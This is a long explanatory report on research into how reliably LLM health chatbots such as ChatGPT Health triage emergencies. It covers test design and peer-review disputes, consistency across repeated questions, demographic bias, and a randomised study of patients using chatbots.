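ChatGPT Health sometimes shows a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One of the original scenarios was a 27-year-old man who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had thought of a method. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal results from blood tests, which don't measure suicide risk.

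Ramaswamy and colleagues then wrote five more scenarios, for a total of seven scenarios and 224 answers.

| Patient's suicidal thoughts | Scenarios | Banner shown |
|---|---|---|
| Active, with a method | 3 | 16 of 96 (17%) |
| Active, without a method | 3 | 23 of 96 (24%) |
| Passive, such as wishing not to wake up | 1 | 2 of 32 (6%) |

The banner was less reliable for patients who had named a method, a pattern Ramaswamy and colleagues call inverted relative to risk. The evidence for an inversion is thin because all 16 banners in the top row came from one scenario and all 23 in the middle row came from another. Some other detail of those two messages could be responsible. An inversion also doesn't fit the results for the patient with passive thoughts, who was in the least immediate danger and saw the banner least often.

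It is much clearer that the banner was unreliable. It was missing from 183 of the 224 answers, and 10 of the 14 vignettes didn't trigger it in any variant. The banner is separate from the text of the reply, so its absence doesn't mean that the reply ignored the danger. For the 27-year-old, every answer recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, a level of urgency the physicians had accepted. But a normal blood test could stop the banner from appearing, so the banner wasn't responding to the risk of suicide.

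### OpenAI's reply and the peer review

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study didn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The quoted statement includes no figures for that performance. OpenAI also told Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, that it welcomed independent research on AI in healthcare.

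OpenAI also says that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. This is a weak defence because the company had presented the product as able to recommend how urgently people should follow up with a clinician. HealthBench, OpenAI's own set of test conversations about health, includes emergency referrals.

The journal's reviewers had raised OpenAI's main objection before publication. In the *Peer Review File*, one of the three wrote that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what consumers type, and that people in a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance. Another wrote that the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write, and suggested letting the product answer freely and sorting the answers into triage levels afterwards.

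Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format because it made the answers easy to score without interpretation, but they listed it as a limitation. They argued that the product was unlikely to do better with real patients, who give less complete information. That may be true of a single message, but in a conversation the product could ask for the missing information, which the prompt did not allow.

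The second of these reviewers was still unconvinced after the revision. The emergencies covered only two conditions, and with the textbook cases included, the product seemed to perform better than the paper had first reported. The reviewer also pointed out that the variants barely changed the answers, so thirty versions of one patient couldn't be counted as thirty patients, and the test was much smaller than one with 960 independent answers.

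ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. Within the same vignette, higher confidence didn't predict a correct answer, so a user couldn't have relied on the score to spot a mistake.

### The same cases with six other models

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, based mainly at Macquarie University in Sydney, later ran the comparison the reviewer had asked for, but on other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered one variant of each of the 60 vignettes, in which the patient was a white man with no obstacle to care and there was no comment from a friend.

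The team tested the models on each case in four formats. One was the original prompt, and another kept its wording but dropped the rules about how to answer. For the other two, a language model rewrote the case as an ordinary message from a patient, with the same facts. The models answered that message in their own words in one format and with a single letter in the other. A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two language models then converted the free-text answers into letters.

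| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 21% |

The emergencies in the last column are the same four vignettes that produced the 52%. With the original prompt, the six models under-triaged the patient in 8 of 48 answers, and all 8 were about the asthma attack without test results. When the models answered in free text, they under-triaged about as often as ChatGPT Health.

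Overall accuracy hardly shows this. It changed by less than six points across the four formats while the rate of missed emergencies tripled.

### "Be seen today"

Every free-text answer counted as a miss had received a C, meaning care within 24 to 48 hours, but the advice was usually more urgent. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient had no way to check them. For asthma without test results, the advice was to go to urgent care or the emergency department within hours.

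The four-step scale has no level for "today". The two models that converted the answers had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they scored the advice as C, which understates its urgency. D would overstate it, because a patient following the advice could reasonably spend the afternoon looking for an urgent care clinic.

Whether such an answer is safe depends on what happens next. A man with diabetes who has a glucose meter can follow the advice within minutes and may reach hospital as soon as he would have if the model had told him to go. A woman with asthma gets a less useful instruction, because she has to judge whether she is well enough for a clinic, and her wheezing may get worse while she decides.

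About 60% of all the free-text answers made their advice to seek emergency care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. The test ended after one reply, but a real conversation could have continued, so the free-text results don't show how the models would perform in ordinary use either.

The experiment does show that the measured rate can vary between 17% and 50% with the same models and the same patients, but it can't show why. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so a model may have given different advice, or similar advice that received a different score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the advice as identical across formats, which their design can't establish.

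Comparing their 17% with ChatGPT Health's 52% is also misleading. On the single variant used to test the six models, ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies. This was partly luck, because it gave the asthma patient without test results the right advice in just one of 16 variants, which happened to be the one used in the comparison.

In a smaller check, the same team used the original prompt with all 16 variants of each of the two emergencies without test results. GPT-5.2 missed none of the 32 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 16, about as many as the 15 ChatGPT Health had missed.

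### How the team narrowed its claim

An earlier version of the paper had a bolder title, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. That version used 17 scenarios that language models drafted under a physician's direction. Five models scored 63.6% on these scenarios with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with ordinary messages and free-text answers.

The most dramatic result was for asthma. The team asked each model about the same patient 25 times with lettered answer choices and 25 times without them.

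| Model | Emergency care recommended, with letters | In free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This seemed to show that the letters caused the misses. But when the team used the original vignettes, free text produced more misses than letters did. The team reports this in the latest version of the paper, whose title now includes "not only model capability", and has withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors. The format can make results better or worse, depending on the model and the wording of the case, so these experiments can't show what ChatGPT Health would have said without the letters.

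Extra instructions can also help one model and hurt another. The team told models to separate how serious an illness might be from how urgently the patient needed care, and then to choose one of four actions. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 86.7% when it simply picked a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 81.7% to 66.7%. Each model ran only once with the new instruction, so small differences mean little, but the 15-point drop is hard to dismiss.

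### Looking inside smaller models

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of the format inside three small models that anyone can download and examine: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. A language model computes a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word it processes. The team trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether emergency care was an acceptable answer for the case.

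The probe separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly when it used the numbers from the case description, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 to 1.00. When it used the numbers from just before the model chose a letter, the area fell to 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen, barely better than guessing. The team concludes that the format probably affects how a model selects its answer rather than how it reads the case.

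Part of this result is unavoidable because the models process text from left to right. The instruction to choose a letter came after the case description, so it couldn't have changed how they processed the case. Qwen's low score is also hard to take at face value, because Qwen still picked an acceptable letter for 75% of the vignettes. Information about urgency must have reached its answer in some form that the probe didn't detect.

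The team also altered the internal features associated with the format, which changed at most 2 of 60 answers. The format therefore correlates with what happens inside the models, but the team has not proved a cause.

Even among these three models, free text had no consistent effect. It raised the smaller Gemma's accuracy by 17 points and lowered the larger Gemma's by 10. Qwen's fell by 7 points, which could be due to chance. The smaller Gemma often chose "in the next few weeks" for patients who needed a doctor within two days. Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, almost as high as in free text. A safety test that uses only one arrangement of the options could badly underestimate such a model.

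### OpenEvidence on the same test

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran all 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that retrieves medical sources before it answers. Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang worked on both this study and the ChatGPT Health study.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
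| Symptoms only | 46.9% | 25% |
| With test results | 56.2% | 0% |
| Patients who could stay at home, over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Symptoms only | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| With test results | 34.4% | 57.8% |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health and over-triaged about as many of the mildest cases. Comments from friends and relatives had no detectable effect on its advice. When cases included test results, however, it recommended unnecessary care to many more patients than ChatGPT Health did.

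OpenEvidence also declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 answers, which the over-triage figures exclude. All the refusals concerned patients with no test results who could have stayed at home or waited for a routine appointment. A physician can respond to a refusal by finding out more. A refusal might help a patient at home if it came with a clear question, but otherwise it could send her to a doctor unnecessarily or leave her with no advice.

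The 12.5% is 8 of 64 answers about the same two illnesses, so it is no better than the 52% as an estimate of performance on emergencies in general. Jia and colleagues also compared their results with the published January results instead of testing both products at the same time.

### What survives on each side

The lettered-answer format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's misses. When the six models tested in Sydney received the original prompt for the asthma attack with test results, all of them chose D, the emergency department, both times. ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in response to the identical prompt and in 12 of the other 15 variants. Yamin and colleagues' reanalysis by cost ratio suggests another partial explanation, that the product gave too much weight to avoiding false alarms, but a patient would still have received the same bad advice.

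ChatGPT Health's five misses on ketoacidosis are few but even harder to excuse, because blood tests had established the diagnosis and its explanations identified it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't dispute that this patient needed emergency care, and the six models they tested recommended it in every format. But those models were tested only on the variant that ChatGPT Health also got right, so their perfect score doesn't show that they would have avoided its five misses.

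OpenAI's critics can't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies, and the figure depends on cases about which doctors can reasonably disagree. The physician who reviewed the Sydney team's work didn't agree that an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences after using an inhaler four times had to go to the emergency department. Three doctors took the opposite view, but the version of this case without test results is a close call. Excluding that version would reduce the misses to 18 of 48, or 37.5%.

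In 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding from the stomach, the three physicians accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the slower option in 72.7% of its answers to these scenarios, and all of those choices counted as correct. If the physicians had required the emergency department for all 12, the under-triage rate would have risen to about 70% of emergencies.

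OpenAI is right that the test left out the rest of the conversation. A follow-up question might have revealed that the asthma patient was getting worse, or it might have produced another reassuring detail for the product to give too much weight. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing this by writing the patient's answers in advance, letting the model ask its questions, and scoring only its final advice.

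Such a test would now have to use a different product. OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT, a new space for medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records* (2026). The results from January can't show whether the new product's advice is any safer.

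## Does a model give the same patient the same advice each time?

A patient who asks a chatbot about her headache will probably act on the first answer. Testing a model once on each case can't show whether she would have received the same advice an hour later, or if she had described the pain differently. Reliability here means giving sound advice every time someone asks about the same patient.

A model can give the same patient different advice for three reasons. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two identical messages can get different replies. The advice can also change when the patient rephrases the question or mentions a detail that shouldn't matter. And the company can change the product between conversations without telling anyone.

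### Two models that each catch 90% of emergencies

Suppose Model C always misses the same tenth of emergencies, such as asthma attacks in people who can still speak in full sentences. Model D instead has a one in ten chance of missing any emergency each time someone asks. A researcher asks both models about 100 emergencies, five times each.

| | Model C | Model D (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught on the first asking | 90 | 90 |
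| Caught all five times | 90 | 59 |
| Missed all five times | 10 | 0 |
| Caught in at least three of five answers | 90 | 99 |

The 59 comes from raising 0.9 to the fifth power, which gives about 0.59. Testing each case only once can't distinguish the two models, but they need different remedies. Software could put each case to Model D five times and follow the majority, which would reduce its misses from 10% to about 1%. Doing the same with Model C wouldn't reduce its misses. Someone has to find out which patients it fails, then retrain it, add a rule for those patients, or send them to a nurse.

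If every patient asks only once, both models miss 10 of every 100 emergencies. But a patient who doubts Model D's advice and asks again has a 90% chance of being told to go to hospital. Model C would repeat its mistake, and she might take the repetition as confirmation. Such repeated errors are common in small models. On 77 of 200 medical exam questions, Google's Gemma 2 chose the same wrong answer under all five phrasings of the prompt, according to *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026).

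### Worst-of-k scoring

Worst-of-k scoring measures how bad a model's answers can get when someone asks the same question several times. A researcher collects k answers to each question and keeps only the lowest score. If three replies to one patient score 80, 75 and 30, the average is about 62 but the worst-of-3 score is 30. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 60 cases, drew k of the ten at random, and averaged the lowest scores across the cases.

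OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and grading criteria written by physicians, also uses a worst-case score. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower for models from 2025. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports large gains for GPT-5.5 Instant on an aggregate of health tests, but an aggregate can rise without much improvement in the worst answers.

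A low worst-of-k score on HealthBench doesn't necessarily mean that a model missed an emergency, because the criteria also cover matters such as completeness and communication. Models C and D miss the same number of the 100 emergencies when each patient asks once, but their worst-of-k scores differ widely. Model C scores 90% for every k, while Model D scores 59% at k = 5 and 35% at k = 10. *CARM* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, treats worst-of-k as a strict measure of repeatability and warns against using it to judge how well a model copes with altered questions.

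### The same question, ten days apart

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about lung and breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. They used the chatbots' public websites, asked each question in a new conversation, and asked it again about ten days later. They classed 50 of the questions as high-risk. In these, the patient needed an ambulance or an emergency department immediately.

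Respiratory physicians compared the two answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They counted a pair as consistent if both answers would lead the patient to do the same thing, even if the wording differed.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent pairs of answers | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Contradictory pairs | 1 of 150 | 3 of 150 | 5 of 150 |
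| Pairs with a major difference in urgency | 2 of 150 | 5 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Acceptable first answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| High-risk patients under-triaged in the first answer | 8% | 16% | 22% |

The most consistent chatbot was also the safest in this test, but most of the failures were not random. ChatGPT-5.5 gave 18 unacceptable answers in the first round, and the published agreement between rounds suggests that it failed about 15 of those questions again. If its failures had been as random as Model D's, only two or three would have recurred. Gemini and Grok repeated roughly three-quarters of their failures. Asking again would therefore have produced an acceptable answer for only a minority of these patients. Xiao and colleagues stress that two answers can be perfectly consistent and both unsafe.

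The under-triage rates are imprecise because each is based on only 50 questions. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% represents four patients, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. The high-risk figures are also slightly inconsistent. No advice can be too urgent for these patients, so any answer that was neither acceptable nor under-triage must have lacked a recommendation. By that reasoning, ChatGPT-5.5 gave four answers without a recommendation, but the study reports only two across all 150 questions. If the other two were also under-triage, the rate would be 12%.

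### Ten runs of the same 50 cases

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave GPT-5.2 the same 50 telephone triage notes ten times and asked it to choose one of five levels of urgency for each. It was right every time on 28 notes, wrong every time on 12, and varied its answer on the other 10.

GPT-5.2 was right 65.8% of the time on average. If it had been equally likely to be right on every note, it would probably have got no more than two of the 50 notes right all ten times. Instead, it was consistently right or consistently wrong on most notes. On the 12 it always got wrong, it chose the same wrong level each time. Most of its errors were over-triage, so they would usually have led to an unnecessary trip rather than a missed emergency.

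Janiszewski and colleagues then narrowed the model's task. Their program picks one of the guidelines that telephone nurses use and has the model answer each of its questions with yes or no. A fixed rule then selects the most urgent level with a "yes". This version was right all ten times on 47 of the 50 notes and at least once on the other three. Model C needs this kind of remedy, one that changes how the program reaches its answer.

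The result may not carry over to ordinary patients, though. The owner of the guidelines wrote the notes specifically to test questions in the guidelines, and its software partner built the program. On two sets of vignettes from other researchers, the program was only 41% and 58% accurate. Clinical experts thought many of those vignettes had too little detail to judge without asking the patient questions. The program can't do this, and it treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent.

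### When only the wording changes

A model that gives identical answers to identical messages can still change its advice when someone rewords the message. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five older models with physicians on cases that included patients' Reddit posts and summaries of people with cancer. For each case, they asked whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed an in-person visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. They had GPT-4o rewrite some cases in a more emotional, colloquial tone or a more anxious, hesitant one. In other versions, they changed or removed the patient's stated sex.

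On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The emotional tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Random variation is unlikely to explain these drops, because each model answered three times and the team used the majority answer. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse.

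However, a rewrite can change the case. A patient who sounds frightened may have reason to be, and a careful doctor might respond to that. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewrite. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen's by 13.0, averaged over all four kinds of rewrite.

The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but this comparison is biased in their favor because the team had selected cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. The drop in the models' accuracy is better evidence, since it shows that the models changed their advice in cases where most physicians saw no reason to.

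### Stigmatising details in emergency records

Hospital notes often include remarks about a patient's past, and some of these affect how seriously staff take the patient. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment that Philip Jarrett and colleagues ran on such remarks and published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. They took records from emergency departments at Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who looked about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later got much worse. The researchers asked three open-source models to choose which patient should have priority.

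*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study in which three models chose between pairs of patients. Given only neutral clinical information, all three picked the patient who would deteriorate in well over half of the comparisons. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the models now preferred the other patient. They ran 221,556 comparisons in total, with 18 kinds of detail.

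| Detail added to the record | Effect on the patient who later got worse |
|---|---|
| Frequent visits to the emergency department | Lost priority in up to 9.4% of comparisons |
| History of psychiatric emergencies | Lost priority in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Stigmatising instead of neutral wording | Lost priority more often, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harmful shift |

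The label for frequent visitors did harm with every model and at both hospitals. The largest effects were 9.4% and 9.5%, and results varied a lot between models. These rates come from pairs of patients who looked equally ill, where a small detail can change the choice. Such a detail would matter less if one patient were obviously sicker, but triage staff often have to choose between similarly ill patients.

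The wording comparison is harder to interpret because the two phrases sometimes gave different facts. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day has a higher risk of an overdose or a serious infection, so if anything the second phrase should raise the patient's priority. A model that lowers it makes a clinical mistake, whether or not the phrase's tone is the cause.

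### Heart attack symptoms in a man and a woman

*Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers* (Khan and Paasche-Orlow, 2026) tested three online symptom checkers in March 2026 by entering the same symptoms for "John" and "Jane", both in their forties. Two of the four vignettes described acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, such as a heart attack. One had the familiar chest pressure. The other had fatigue, jaw ache, back pain, nausea and breathlessness but no chest pain, a pattern more common in women than in men.

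| Symptom checker | With chest pressure | Without chest pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Isabel | Heart attack ranked 1st for John, 3rd for Jane | 3rd for John, 1st for Jane |
| Docus AI | High probability for both | High for John, moderate for Jane |
| Ada | 5 in 10 for John, 4 in 10 for Jane | 6 in 100 for John, 3 in 100 for Jane |

Isabel's results favoured John in one vignette and Jane in the other. John's report from Docus AI described immediate medical attention as "crucial", while Jane's described prompt evaluation only as "important". The justifications for the two estimates contradicted each other, since John's report described such symptoms as typical of men and Jane's described them as typical of women.

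These differences matter if they change the advice. With chest pressure, Ada's estimates of 50% and 40% both warrant an ambulance. Without it, the estimates are 6% for John and 3% for Jane. The referral threshold for a cost ratio of 20 is 4.8%, so a program that applied that threshold to heart attacks alone would send John to hospital and keep Jane at home. Ada actually gave the heart attack entry the same "seek emergency care" label for both patients, but listed it third for John and fifth for Jane.

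Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered each case only once, always starting with John's. Some of the differences could therefore be ordinary variation between runs, and they present the results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

### Many changes, little bias

In *EQUITRIAGE*, a much larger test of hospital triage, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models assign ESI levels to 9,346 pairs of vignettes built from Boston emergency records. The vignettes in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name. Gemini-3-Flash assigned different levels in 11.7% of pairs, but when an identical prompt was repeated, it changed the level only about 0.4% of the time. Across the five models, the share of pairs given different levels ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super.

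A model can change its answers often yet show little overall bias against either sex. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the male and female versions of a patient different urgency levels, the woman got the less urgent one 2.15 times as often as the man (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44). For Gemini the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52). Nemotron changed its answer far more often than either, but its ratio was 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98), slightly unfavourable to men. Nemotron could pass an audit that compared only the average level for men and women, even though nearly half of its patients would get a different level if their name and sex changed.

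Removing the name, age and sex from the vignettes reduced Gemini's rate of changes from 11.7% to 0.5% and only slightly reduced its agreement with the recorded triage levels. However, removing age and sex could discard medically relevant information. Telling the models to reason step by step increased changes in four of the five models and reduced agreement with the recorded levels in all five.

### How much a finding of no difference can rule out

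Some tests have found no clear demographic effect, but small tests can easily miss one. In the ChatGPT Health study, the confidence interval for the difference in under-triage between Black and white patients was 22 percentage points wide. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take more than 2,000 independent patients in each group if under-triage rates were around 15%.

*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) notes that an earlier finding of no demographic effect was based on only 45 vignettes. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* describes a 45-vignette test in which researchers added "White" or "Black" to each case and asked GPT-4 again. Even if the added word had changed none of the 45 triage answers, the true share of cases it affects could be as high as 6.4% (the 95% upper limit).

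The lack of a consistent race effect in Jarrett's study is stronger evidence. If the team divided its comparisons evenly, it tested each patient detail about 2,000 times per model at each hospital, enough to measure a rate near 9% to within about 1.2 percentage points. A sample that size would easily reveal an effect as large as the one for frequent visitors. But "no consistent shift" doesn't rule out an effect in one of the models, and all three had to choose between two patients instead of assigning a triage level.

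Another experiment did find a consistent effect of race, in the opposite direction from the nurses' bias at Kaiser Permanente. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes how Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang had teams of language models triage 120 real emergency cases, with and without the patient's race. The teams rated Black patients as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and showed no difference in the other three. The runs reused the same cases, so they are not 60 independent tests, and the consistent direction doesn't measure the size of the shift.

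Some models under-triage women, others show almost no bias, and the effect of race seems to depend on the model and the task. These results therefore don't support a general claim that language models under-triage women or Black patients. A hospital would have to test the model it plans to use, as Jarrett recommends.

### Updates that users can't see

A test result can also go out of date without visible sign. Xiao and colleagues could check only the model name on each website. The company behind a model could have changed the underlying version, the hidden instructions or the safety settings between the two rounds, so the researchers don't attribute the differences between answers to chance alone.

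Many updates improve the advice. OpenAI released new models to free users in March and May 2026, and says that the share of health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Physicians found that the May model, GPT-5.5 Instant, missed fewer warning signs than older models. But a better average doesn't guarantee better advice for every patient. If an old version misses five emergencies in a set of 100 and the new version misses five different ones, both score 95%, but the update has put five patients in danger whose emergencies the old version would have caught.

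A hospital can look for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of cases after every update. It needs to ask about each case several times, because with a model like Model D, a tester who asks once before an update and once after has a 9% chance of seeing a right answer turn into a wrong one, even if the update changed nothing. The hospital can also ask its supplier not to change the model without notice. Someone using a public chatbot at home has no such agreement and may not know that the model has changed since it last gave her good advice.

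## What changes when patients describe their own symptoms?

The writer of a vignette has already done part of the triage nurse's job by picking out the relevant facts and putting them in a sensible order. A vignette about the woman with the headache would state that the pain peaked within a minute. If she typed the message herself, she might mention a terrible headache and a stiff neck and ask whether sleeping badly caused them. She might not mention how quickly the pain came on, because she has no reason to know that it matters.

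A missing detail of this kind can change the advice, as it often did with Auger and Scott's incomplete headache histories. In a real conversation, the chatbot may be able to recover the missing facts, but it can also fail in new ways.

### Five steps from symptom to hospital

| Step | How the emergency can get lost |
|---|---|
| She describes her symptoms | She mentions the pain but not how suddenly it began |
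| The chatbot asks questions | It asks about stress, or asks nothing |
| The chatbot gives advice | It suggests a dark room and painkillers |
| She interprets the advice | She reads "probably a migraine" and skips the warning below it |
| She acts | She decides to wait until her husband gets home |

If each of five steps independently goes right for 95% of patients with an emergency, only 77% of them get to hospital. But a later step can make up for an earlier failure, for example when a patient who left out the sudden onset of symptoms mentions it when asked.

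People may leave out more when they write to a machine than when they write to a doctor. The University of Würzburg describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote simulated reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read them. The reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency. They were also slightly shorter, at about 228 characters compared with 255, according to Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests*. The difference is only a few words, but leaving out a word such as "suddenly" could change how urgent a headache seems.

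### The Oxford experiment

The best evidence on the whole exchange between patient and model comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

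In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, including details that didn't matter, so participants had to decide what was relevant.

The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and could send it as many messages as they liked. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the NHS website. Each group gave 600 answers.

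Participants chose one of five dispositions: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right disposition for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one of those conditions counted as correct.

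The team also gave each scenario directly to the models, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition named, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition mentioned during a chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Correct disposition, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that it did so in no more than about 48% of its answers. It was also better at naming the dangerous conditions on the doctors' lists.

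None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the correct disposition. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. All the groups tended to underestimate the urgency of cases. The 43.0% covers both mild and dangerous scenarios, so it doesn't show how often participants missed emergencies.

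Accuracy dropped much more from model to user for naming conditions than for choosing a disposition, mainly because the models alone were already mediocre at dispositions. Llama 3 alone chose the right disposition less than half the time, and the further drop among its users could be due to chance. Even a participant who gave the model every fact and followed its advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place for care.

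Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

Nobody in the study was ill, and the participants worked from written descriptions of symptoms. Someone with a real headache has to notice what is wrong and put it into words, which is harder, but she can also answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. Fear might make her more or less careful.

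The models are also more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but were unsure whether patients using them would do better.

### Where the exchange broke down

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone and in about 69% of their chats with participants. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. More than half of the drop therefore happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

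To see what went wrong earlier, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

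Two participants sent GPT-4o similar messages about the student's headache. Both described terrible pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. A triage nurse would have asked the first participant about this. The advice to lie down was wrong even without this detail, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis.

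Some of the models' other mistakes had little to do with missing symptoms. In one reply, a model focused on "Saudi Arabia", which the participant had mentioned only in passing. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and advised calling "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number.

Participants also had trouble picking the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. One participant trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

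The experiment ended when participants chose a disposition, so it doesn't show what people do next. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites. The survey covered all kinds of health information, and people may follow advice to stay home more readily than advice to spend the night in an emergency department.

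### Do chatbots ask before they advise?

A triage nurse who lacks an important fact asks for it. *CARE-Bench* tests whether chatbots do the same by revealing each patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage, the chatbot must choose whether to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care.

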